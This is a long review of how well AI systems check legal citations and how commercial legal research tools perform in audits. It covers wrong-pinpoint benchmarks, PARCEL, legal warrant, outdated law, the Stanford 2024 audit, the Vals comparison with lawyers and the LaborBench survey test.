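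Models can also confuse whole cases in the same way, though they rarely do. One model accepted *Bartlett v. Strickland*, a Voting Rights Act case, as the source of a quotation from *Wesberry v. Sanders* about the Constitution's Elections Clause. Both cases are about electoral districts.

Models may accept a wrong page partly because they remember the case. In another example, a paragraph cites *SEC v. Chenery*, a famous administrative law case, for the point that an agency need not justify its decisions "in any particular manner". GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and continued the quotation with "or with artistic refinement". It had probably learned the sentence in training and attributed it to the page it was given. A model that has learned more about a case can judge a claim plausible with less reliance on the page.

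A plain text search can catch many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 failed to notice a wrong page and the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a search would have caught the error. In the other 8%, the words did appear on the supposedly wrong page, and some of those citations may have been acceptable.

Verma then used a stricter prompt to tell the models to look for any quoted words on the page, to judge that page instead of the case in general, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words are there. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Recall on wrong pages in opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but false positive rates also rose, by 1 to 25 points across the two collections. Verma concludes that the prompt made models flag more citations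 without making them better at telling wrong ones from correct ones.

That conclusion seems too pessimistic. On court opinions, the gap between recall and the false positive rate widened for all 14 configurations except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5%, while its false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 5.1%.

### What the rates mean for one brief

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 5 of them with a wrong pinpoint. At its rates for court opinions, GPT-5 would find 5 × 0.555 = 2.8 of the errors and wrongly flag 95 × 0.116 = 11.0 of the correct citations. The same calculation gives the other rows.

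| | Wrong pages found | Wrong pages missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 20% |
| GPT-5, stricter prompt | 3.4 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 35% |

In round numbers, GPT-5 finds 3 errors and raises 11 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 finds 2 errors and raises 4 false alarms. With the stricter prompt, Claude finds almost as many errors as GPT-5 does with the ordinary prompt, and raises fewer than half as many false alarms.

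A lawyer who reads only the 14 flagged pages instead of all 100 saves a lot of time but will still file a brief with about two wrong pages. Of the citations GPT-5 passes, 2.6% are wrong, compared with 5% before the check. If the brief had only one wrong page, GPT-5 would have a slightly better than even chance of catching it and would still wrongly flag 11 others.

Verma counts every original citation as correct, so some of those false alarms may be real errors by the lawyers, as on LePhantomCite. The false positive rates also appear to cover citations with and without page numbers, and the rate for pinpoints alone could differ.

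The planted errors have had only a small human check. Three legal analysts each labelled 23 citations from each collection, including 10 that all three labelled. Their verdicts matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, but one analyst matched only 70% for briefs. The analysts had the full cited opinion, while the models had only the cited page. The paper classes 7 of the 10 shared brief citations as related-case errors, which must be a slip because that collection contains no errors of that type.

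But mislabelled items can't explain most of the missed errors. Even if 12% of the altered pages did support the claim, and GPT-5 rightly accepted all of them, its recall on the real errors would be about 63% instead of 55.5%.

Verma also tried swapping in a case that the cited opinion criticises or distinguishes (explains why it does not apply). With the ordinary prompt, the models caught between 68% and 100% of these errors, which suggests they are easier to detect than wrong pages, although the paper suggests they may be even harder. But each set had fewer than 40 examples, and GPT-4o reached its high scores by also rejecting about three-quarters of the valid citations.

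### Contradicted claims and missing support

Scores were much higher on a test called PARCEL. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built it around explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". They showed a model examples from real briefs to teach it the style, and the model then wrote new claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025.

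This produced 849 supported claims, which the model altered in two ways. It created refuted claims by, for example, changing "affirmed" to "reversed" or attributing the majority's holding to the dissent. It created "not found" claims, which the decision neither supports nor refutes, by adding material such as a plausible detail or a precedent that the court never discussed. Of the 3,396 claims in the full set, half are refuted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are not found. The models under test received the whole decision and one claim, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

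Accuracy ranged from 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.97 for Gemini 3 Flash. Across all seven models, 15.4% of the not-found claims were wrongly accepted as supported, compared with 4.3% of the refuted ones. Contradictions are easier to spot because a sentence in the decision conflicts with the claim, whereas a model has to check the whole text to establish that something is missing. The gap was wide for Llama, which accepted 49% of the not-found claims and 4% of the refuted ones, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted both kinds at nearly the same rate (3.7% and 3.4%).

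Claims that mentioned an uncited precedent were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 72%. A text search for the precedent's name would do most of the checking here too.

PARCEL's scores are so much higher than Verma's for several reasons:

- It has no page-level test. Its false claims are wrong about the decision as a whole, while Verma's wrong-page citations attach a claim that is true of the case to a page that doesn't support it.
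- The claims are synthetic, and many of the alterations reverse something the decision states outright. Lawyers and chatbots also overstate cases in less clear-cut ways.
- The same Gemini model that scored highest appears to have written the claims. It may find its own style of error easier to recognise.
- Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels.

At least one label is debatable. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, and nearly all the models accepted it. The decision gives only the section number of the traffic law, so the claim was labeled "not found". Demir and Canbaz count the models' answer as a failure because the models drew on outside knowledge of what that section covers. This is right under the strict definition of groundedness, but a lawyer would hardly object to the citation.

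PARCEL therefore provides good evidence that current models can notice when a claim contradicts a decision when given its full text, but very little evidence about whether they can check a pinpoint citation.

### When the right authority is missing

In both tests, the model answers a question about one source. During research, a model more often has several candidate sources, and sometimes none is right. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case but leaves out the note stating that case's holding, and the model has to pick the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

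One excerpt says a court should not introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and cites a case called *In re Bernal*. All six general language models in the study chose the substituted holding, which also contains the word "remedy" but concerns whether someone had pursued one in time.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which build on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. The table shows some of the results.

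| | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev seems the most cautious, but its caution did little to reduce wrong citations overall. Over the whole test, Jev cited a wrong holding in roughly 18% of items and Gemini in roughly 19%, while Jev abstained needlessly six times as often as Gemini did. When the right holding was available, Jev chose a wrong one more often than Gemini.

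Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and sent everything else to a person, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. Needless reviews, in which the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Suppose a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as a needless review. The total harm per 100 items is then 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair, so the pair does less harm whenever *k* is above about 1.1. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research, but a wrong citation in a court filing must be far more than 1.1 times as bad as an extra lookup. A person would also have to deal with the items that had no right answer, so the total workload is more than 12.7% of items.

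The study doesn't show how leading models behave. The general models in it were mostly small and cheap, and ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Their input included only an excerpt from the citing opinion, not the cited case. Memory may have helped them, because the strongest models could pick the right holding from the citation alone about three-quarters of the time. Demir also designed 31% of the items to have a missing authority, and the share in real legal research could be quite different.

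### Legal warrant

A source can support a claim word for word and still not be the law that applies to the person asking. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that tests should measure what they call legal warrant, which is whether an authority justifies a claim for the given jurisdiction, date and stage of the case.

In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the wrong answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still bring. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the other side had been a private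 company.

A lookup would pass the 30-day answer, and so would a checker that compared the cited rule with a sentence paraphrasing it. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore define warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds only if the authority

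- exists,
- supports the claim,
- applies in that context,
- is current on the relevant date, and
- has the legal force that the answer gives it.

An answer would fail the last condition if it presented a dissent or a trial court's ruling as binding law.

A grader would assess only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does. Each claim would be labeled as directly supported, supported by inference, partially supported, contradicted, not addressed, out of scope or a matter of unsettled law. A separate grade would cover whether the system was right to answer, narrow the answer, ask for more facts, warn the user, correct a false premise or decline.

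Each claim would also carry a weight based on the harm it could do. The weighted error is the total weight of the unwarranted claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose an answer makes three correct background statements, each with a weight of 1, and gets the deadline wrong, with a weight of 5. Its plain error rate is 1/4, or 25%, and its weighted error is 5/8, or about 63%. The weighted error better describes how useful the answer is to the person relying on it, although the weights are a matter of judgment.

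There is little evidence so far that this would change anything. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand: one that states the usual rule, one that refuses, and one that gives the rule with its conditions. They labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities in these 18 answers. By their labels, all 18 passed the check that the source exists, but only 7 responded appropriately. However, they had written the answers to make these measures differ, and they didn't test a real system. The pilot shows that people can apply the labels but, as Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge, it can't show how often real systems fail in this way.

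*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, comes closer to such a test because it grades reports that real systems wrote. It scores each citation on whether the source exists, how faithfully the report describes it, and whether it applies to the claim. It multiplies the three scores, so a citation that fails completely on one of them gets a zero, and averages the results into a trust score.

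Giving the model Qwen3.6-plus a search tool for statutes and then one for cases raised its score for legal evidence from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered its trust score from 0.80 to 0.74. The model cited only 4 cases across all 72 reports with no tools and 146 with case search, but it described cases less reliably than statutes. The trust score alone would also be misleading, because the legal product Farui scored highest (0.91) but covered less than half of what the reports needed.

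### Outdated and inapplicable law

Some AI-assisted court filings rely on out-of-date law. Pfefferkorn notes in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that Charlotin's database classes reliance on overturned cases as a separate error from fabrication and misrepresentation. Most tests can't detect the use of out-of-date law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades a model on whether it used the right version of the law.

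They also checked 156,650 decisions by Thai courts. About half of them, and 67% of those by the Supreme Court, cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, an insured woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the court when given the old text but awarded the sister the money when given the current text. It cited the correct section both times, so a test that only compared section numbers would have marked both citations correct.

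Thirteen open models lost only 0.25 points out of 10 on average when they read the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the time. They lost 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, and none on the 331 where only the wording had. When the section had been repealed and the models had no text to read, they lost 0.79 points. These averages understate the risk for an individual client, because an amendment either leaves the answer unchanged or, as in the sister's case, reverses it.

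Without documents, models are more likely to give a figure that was never law than one that has expired. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tests models on amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on particular dates. Claude Opus 5.5, answering from memory, got 46.7% of 880 questions right. Another 6.5% of its answers were values from an earlier version of the rule, and 46.4% were wrong in some other way, usually a figure that appears nowhere in the rule's recorded history. The outdated share is probably a little low, because for 234 of the questions an earlier value equals the correct one.

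A smaller study of Indian contract law found a sharper drop in scores on recent changes to the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity scored between 80% and 100% on questions about the formation of contracts. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT scored 70%, Meta AI 50% and Perplexity 60%, so the best and worst systems were only two answers apart.

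A court decision is no longer good authority once a later court overrules it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case for 73% of the 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases, and GPT-5 for 71%. When given the name of the earlier case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it, GPT-5 correctly answered yes 75% of the time and wrongly answered no in 55 cases. On the first task, GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of the pairs since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, a small sample of 17.

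A model sometimes detects the criticism in an opinion but misidentifies its target. Demir and Canbaz give an example from their test of citator labels. A court corrected a claimant's overly broad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and the model misclassified this as narrowing *Kail* itself.

Jurisdiction causes a similar problem, and users often don't state theirs. In one of Taranukhin and Shwartz's prompts, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. "Generally 30 days" may well be true somewhere, but not necessarily where the tenant lives. The model should ask where the tenant lives and when they gave notice, and explain how to request repairs in the meantime. Refusing to answer avoids giving a false deadline, but it also fails because it doesn't help the tenant.

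### Cost and disagreement

Labelling warrant takes expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes per prompt for a first draft of the labels, and another 20 to 40 minutes for legal review of difficult cases. They estimate a total of 125 to 250 hours for 250 prompts with three sample answers each. This is feasible for a research group, and about what similar legal benchmarks have needed.

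Labeling answers from new systems takes more expert time than the initial work. Multiple-choice questions need an expert only once, to write the answer key, but each new system's free-form answers contain new claims that someone has to label. If labeling one answer takes a third as long as labeling three, each new system would need roughly 40 to 80 hours, not counting any second opinion. The NitiBench+ leaderboard has 33 models, and labeling answers from that many would take well over a thousand hours. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest letting a model propose the labels and having experts confirm the high-risk ones. That would save time, but a model that accepted the 30-day rule as support would miss the errors the method is meant to find, unless an expert also reviewed the claims it approved.

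Experts will also disagree. Verma's analysts only had to answer yes or no, and one of them still disagreed with the intended label on 30% of the brief citations. Seven labels for support, plus judgments about jurisdiction and legal force, leave more room for disagreement. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose reporting agreement separately for each part of the record and marking contested questions as unsettled. That is sensible where courts have split, but it doesn't help when one expert has misread the source. A benchmark would need a third reviewer to distinguish these cases.

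The expense is easiest to justify for deadlines, eligibility and choice of court, where one wrong sentence can make someone lose their case and the correct rule is usually clear enough for experts to agree on. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose starting with 20 to 50 prompts of this kind and the outputs of several real systems, with two experts labelling each answer. They accept that the case for warrant would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdict reached with simpler measures.

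## Audits of commercial legal research products

Most lawyers who research with AI use a finished product that takes a question, chooses its own documents and writes an answer with citations. Any of those steps can go wrong, so an audit tests the whole product by asking it realistic legal questions and having people grade the answers. Published results vary widely. In a 2024 audit, products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. In a 2025 audit, three products from smaller companies scored higher than practising lawyers.

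### Why closed products are hard to audit

Someone testing a commercial research product sees the answer and usually a list of the documents the search found, but not which passages the product gave to its model. If the answer overlooks an important exception, the tester often can't tell whether the search missed the passage stating it or the model misread that passage.

Vendors also make audits harder by restricting access to their products. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, so Magesh and colleagues pasted every question into a chat window by hand. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and allowed it only after the researchers had released their first results, which did not cover that product.

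The products also change without notice. Magesh and colleagues saw answers change during their study and could not tell whether the vendor had altered its own software or switched to a newer model. Testing also reveals the questions to the vendor, who can fix those answers without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers withheld a random half of their dataset from public release so that later models would not be trained on it, but the vendors had already received all of it.

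A researcher can avoid some of these obstacles by asking vendors to take part. The vendors may then set conditions, such as a right to withdraw before publication.

### The Stanford audit of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published their audit in a journal in 2025 but ran the questions between March and May 2024. They preregistered the study on 22 March, publicly filing their 202 questions before putting them to the products, so they could not keep only the questions that the products got wrong. The exception was one question, on abortion law, which they had already tried. They also reworded a few others during testing, but leaving those out made little difference to the results.

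| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Has a state court decided a prisoner's claim "on the merits" if it gave reasons but never mentioned federal law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can steal sunlight by blocking someone's solar panels? |
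| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser v. Cynosure*? |

The researchers graded every answer by hand, first as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer is grounded if its key statements cite valid and relevant authority, and ungrounded if they cite nothing. It is misgrounded if they cite a source that does not support them or does not apply, as when *Miranda* is the citation for a right to same-sex marriage. The final categories combine the two grades:

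- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect or misgrounded.

To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original grade on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

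Here κ was 0.77, which implies that graders would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance. A κ of 0.77 is good for legal questions without a fixed answer, but the graders still disagreed on about one grade in seven.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
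| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, answering without retrieving any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three products had lower rates, but two of them largely because they gave fewer complete answers. The last column, calculated from the rounded figures, shows that when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave an answer with sources, it was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time. Magesh and colleagues found that these answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers are more understandable, since it searches only Thomson Reuters' own practice guides and not case law.

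The audit probably overstates how much retrieval helped, because GPT-4 and the products received different prompts. GPT-4's prompt included instructions to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", while the products received only the question. Without the instruction not to hedge, GPT-4 might have declined to answer more often.

Westlaw was at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If both products made errors at the same rate per word, we can estimate the effect of length. About 79% of Lexis+ AI's answers were free of hallucination, so at Westlaw's length about 0.79^(350/219), or 69%, would be. Length alone would therefore raise the hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%, which accounts for less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, whose rate was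 44%.

The two products also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw usually found relevant documents, but reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. It cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case.

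Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, this filtering removed the citation a lawyer would need to discover that the case had been overruled.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, including ones about splits between courts and recent changes in the law, to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. Even a single-digit hallucination rate would have refuted that claim, and the audit's rates were higher. They do not estimate how often the products failed in ordinary use, and a firm whose lawyers mostly ask routine questions would probably have seen fewer errors.

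### LexisNexis's reply and the age of the figures

In a reply published by Legal Dive, Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at LexisNexis, said that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, but he gave no figure. He also defended the phrase "hallucination-free linked legal citations", saying that a link means the user can open the source, and that citations lack a link when the company could not validate them. The presence or absence of a link therefore helps users judge whether a case exists, but not whether it supports the answer.

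Pfeifer's objection about timing is stronger. Magesh and colleagues finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its retrieval system later that month. The researchers accept that their results do not cover the newer version.

The objection is much stronger two years later. Charlotin, who keeps the database of court cases, argues in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that people who cite the study against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe". He thinks both legal products and general models are now far more accurate. He is just as dismissive of the idea that models with retrieval or reasoning never hallucinate, which he says practice constantly disproves.

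Charlotin is right that nobody should quote 17% or 33% as the error rate of a current product. The models behind these tools have improved a great deal, and LexisNexis has replaced its product several times. It introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*, renamed the whole platform after it in February 2026. But Charlotin offers no new measurements of the same products to replace the old figures, which may be why researchers still cite them. Demir (October 2026) and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) both use them to introduce the problem.

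### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

Charlotin compared vendors' current web pages with archived copies. In spring 2024, LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the claim, although the old wording remains in the page's address and on the company's Australian site. One litigant had quoted that paragraph to a court to explain why they relied on Lexis+ AI, but was still fined $3,500.

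Other companies softened their claims in much the same way. Casetext, the start-up that built CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought it, had stated that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters now writes in *Beyond chatbots* that building CoCounsel on Westlaw and Practical Law "reduces hallucination risk". vLex replaced a passage on "safeguarding against hallucination" with advice to trust but verify. By contrast, Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, one of the best-known legal AI companies, ever promised outputs without hallucinations. Harvey published a benchmark of its own hallucination rate in October 2024.

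Vendors' newer claims are more honest but harder to test. A single invented case is enough to disprove "hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* instead uses the phrase "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which no experiment could disprove. Testing "reduces hallucination risk" would require a hallucination rate and a baseline to compare it with.

### The Vals comparison with lawyers

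In its *VLAIR* audit, published in October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested research tools from three legal start-ups (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings supplied 200 questions meant to resemble everyday work, each with a reference answer and the expected sources. Vals AI discarded one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

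Vals AI put each question to each product at least three times in July 2025. Lawyers at one US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. Vals AI then removed anything that would identify who had written an answer, and at least two lawyers or law librarians scored it. A third person checked every score of zero. The overall score weights three parts:

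Score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Authoritativeness covers whether the answer cites relevant and valid sources, and appropriateness covers whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client without changes.

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored an average of 6 points higher on sources, which count for 40% of the overall score, so this added 2.4 points and accounts for most of their small lead. This suggests that paying for a legal database improves a lawyer's citations more than the answers. But ChatGPT did better on sources for questions that needed the latest information, because it could search the open web.

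The lawyers may have scored lower without making more mistakes. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI suggests that they lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer, though a client might well prefer a shorter answer.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. If the lawyers had won all 49 of the remaining questions, the AI products would still have been ahead by

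(150 × 31 − 49 × 9) / 199 ≈ 21 points.

The overall scores, which are a safer guide, put them only 5 to 9 points ahead. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, perhaps using only the best AI answer to each question, but it doesn't say so.

The report also does not give a hallucination rate. A firm worried about false citations would need one, because an accuracy score of 80% could mean either that a fifth of the answers were wrong or that nearly all of them were right but incomplete.

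### Vendors that stayed out

LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies in the Stanford audit, did not opt in to this one, and that vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.

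Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. In its first study, from February 2025, which covered tasks such as summarising documents, vendors could withdraw from individual tasks, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Lexis+ AI withdrew from every task except legal research. Vals AI then moved legal research into the separate October study, and LexisNexis did not take part in that either.

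Letting vendors withdraw can distort the results even when the grading is fair. If five products scored 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84, and the two lowest withdrew, the published average would rise from 72 to 78, and readers couldn't tell that the weaker scores existed. A vendor may have other reasons to withdraw, such as a product that is about to change, so a missing name isn't proof of a bad result. But the scores of 74% to 78% come from products whose vendors were willing to publish them, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the market.

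Vals AI may also have a financial conflict of interest, since it discloses a customer relationship with one or more of the participants, which it does not name. It also has a working connection with Harvey, since Vals AI (2026) publishes results on the held-out part of a benchmark that Harvey created. Blind grading by outside lawyers and librarians protects well against favouritism in the scores, but not against rules that suit vendors, such as the right to withdraw.

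Participants use good results in their marketing. Alexi (2025) announced that the study had validated its performance and pointed out that many well-known companies had chosen not to participate. Thomson Reuters, which did not participate, recommends independent benchmarks to buyers in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. In the first Vals study, it had entered four tasks and beaten the lawyers in all of them.

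### Fifty-state surveys and a faulty answer key

Lawyers and officials often need to know how a rule varies from state to state, for example which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefit. Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell AI tools that survey state laws within minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on LaborBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key comes from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile. The test used 1,647 questions of 40 types, with most types repeated for many states.

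The Stanford researchers also tested their own tool, STARA. It divides each state's code into provisions, adds the definitions and cross-references each one depends on, and has a model decide which provisions are relevant.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, corrected key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

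The commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI far too often reported laws that states did not have. For instance, it reported that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but the provisions it cited, on food stamp recovery and child support, do not authorise such a deduction. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws it should have found.

The paper reports inconsistent scores for its baselines. An ordinary RAG system has an accuracy of 70% in the abstract but 66% in the results table. A program that always answers yes has an F1 of 73% in the text but 67% in the table, which also lists its accuracy as 50%.

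Neither version of the always-yes score fits the other results. Westlaw AI gave 596 false positives with a precision of 50%, so about 596 of its yes answers were right. Its recall was 91%, so the answer key must contain about 596 / 0.91 = 655 yes answers, or 40% of the total. STARA's figures also imply 40%, and those of Lexis+ AI imply about 45%. A program that always said yes would then have an F1 of only 57% to 62%. Lexis+ AI still falls below that, but Westlaw AI does not, contrary to the paper's claim that both did worse. The tools look no better when judged by accuracy, though. A program that always said no would be right 55% to 60% of the time, about as often as Westlaw AI.

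Many of STARA's apparent errors were errors in the answer key. Afane and colleagues looked up all 181 of its false positives in the state codes and concluded that in 135 cases STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed the provision. For example, the key listed financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving the repayment of overpaid benefits, but the state's code also allows a waiver when repayment would be unfair or when the employer pressured the worker. For Michigan alone, the key had nine omissions in 31 questions.

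Those 135 omissions are 8% of the key, so a tool that answered every question correctly would have scored about 92% before the correction. An imperfect key lowers the scores of good tools most. Three-quarters of STARA's apparent false positives were correct, compared with 5 of the 47 that the researchers checked for Westlaw AI.

The researchers corrected only STARA's score, because checking the hundreds of false positives from Westlaw AI would have taken too long. Each of the 135 corrections changes a "no" in the answer key to a "yes", so applying them to the other tools would raise a tool's score where it had answered yes and lower it where it had answered no. If Westlaw AI had answered yes to all 135, its accuracy would rise by 135 / 1,647, or 8 points, from 58% to 66%. Lexis+ AI had only 97 false positives, so at best it would gain 97 answers and lose the other 38, which would raise its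 score from 64% to about 68%. STARA would still lead after these corrections, but comparing its corrected 92% with the other tools' uncorrected scores exaggerates the lead.

The correction also favours STARA because the researchers reviewed the answers on which STARA and the key disagreed, and such a review can only raise STARA's score. They did not systematically recheck the provisions that both had marked as absent, some of which may exist.

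The conditions were not equal in other respects:

- Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, about the length of two sentences, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that came with each question. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters and received the full text.
- STARA's developers ran it themselves, with keyword filters that they had written for these types of question. An ordinary subscriber to Westlaw or Lexis would have no such help.
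- STARA needs about 3.3 hours to survey fifty states on one question, or 50 minutes if it runs four tasks at once. The commercial tools are built to take minutes.
- Lexis+ AI does better on a few states at a time. On a sample of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

The character limit is part of the product, so it is fair to count it against Westlaw AI when judging whether the tool can do a survey. But the comparison does not show that Westlaw's technology is worse at interpreting statutes than STARA, because the two did not receive the same question. The last result on the list may be more useful to a lawyer. Someone who needs an answer for three states should ask about only those three instead of running a full survey.

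### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Suppose a product correctly reports that a state can deduct food stamp debts, but one of its four citations, for a key step in the explanation, is to a statute that does not apply. Magesh and colleagues would count the answer as hallucinated, and that result would matter most to a lawyer who copied the citation into a brief. The Vals graders might give the answer full marks for accuracy (50 points) and appropriateness (10 points) and 75% for its sources (30 of 40 points), for an overall score of 90%. LaborBench would count it as correct, because only the yes or no is scored.

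The questions also differ. Magesh and colleagues looked for difficult points of law, while the Vals questions came from everyday practice and specified which jurisdiction to search. That instruction removes one of the most common causes of error in the Stanford audit, relying on authority that does not apply. LaborBench requires a complete search of fifty codes, and missing a single section makes an answer wrong.

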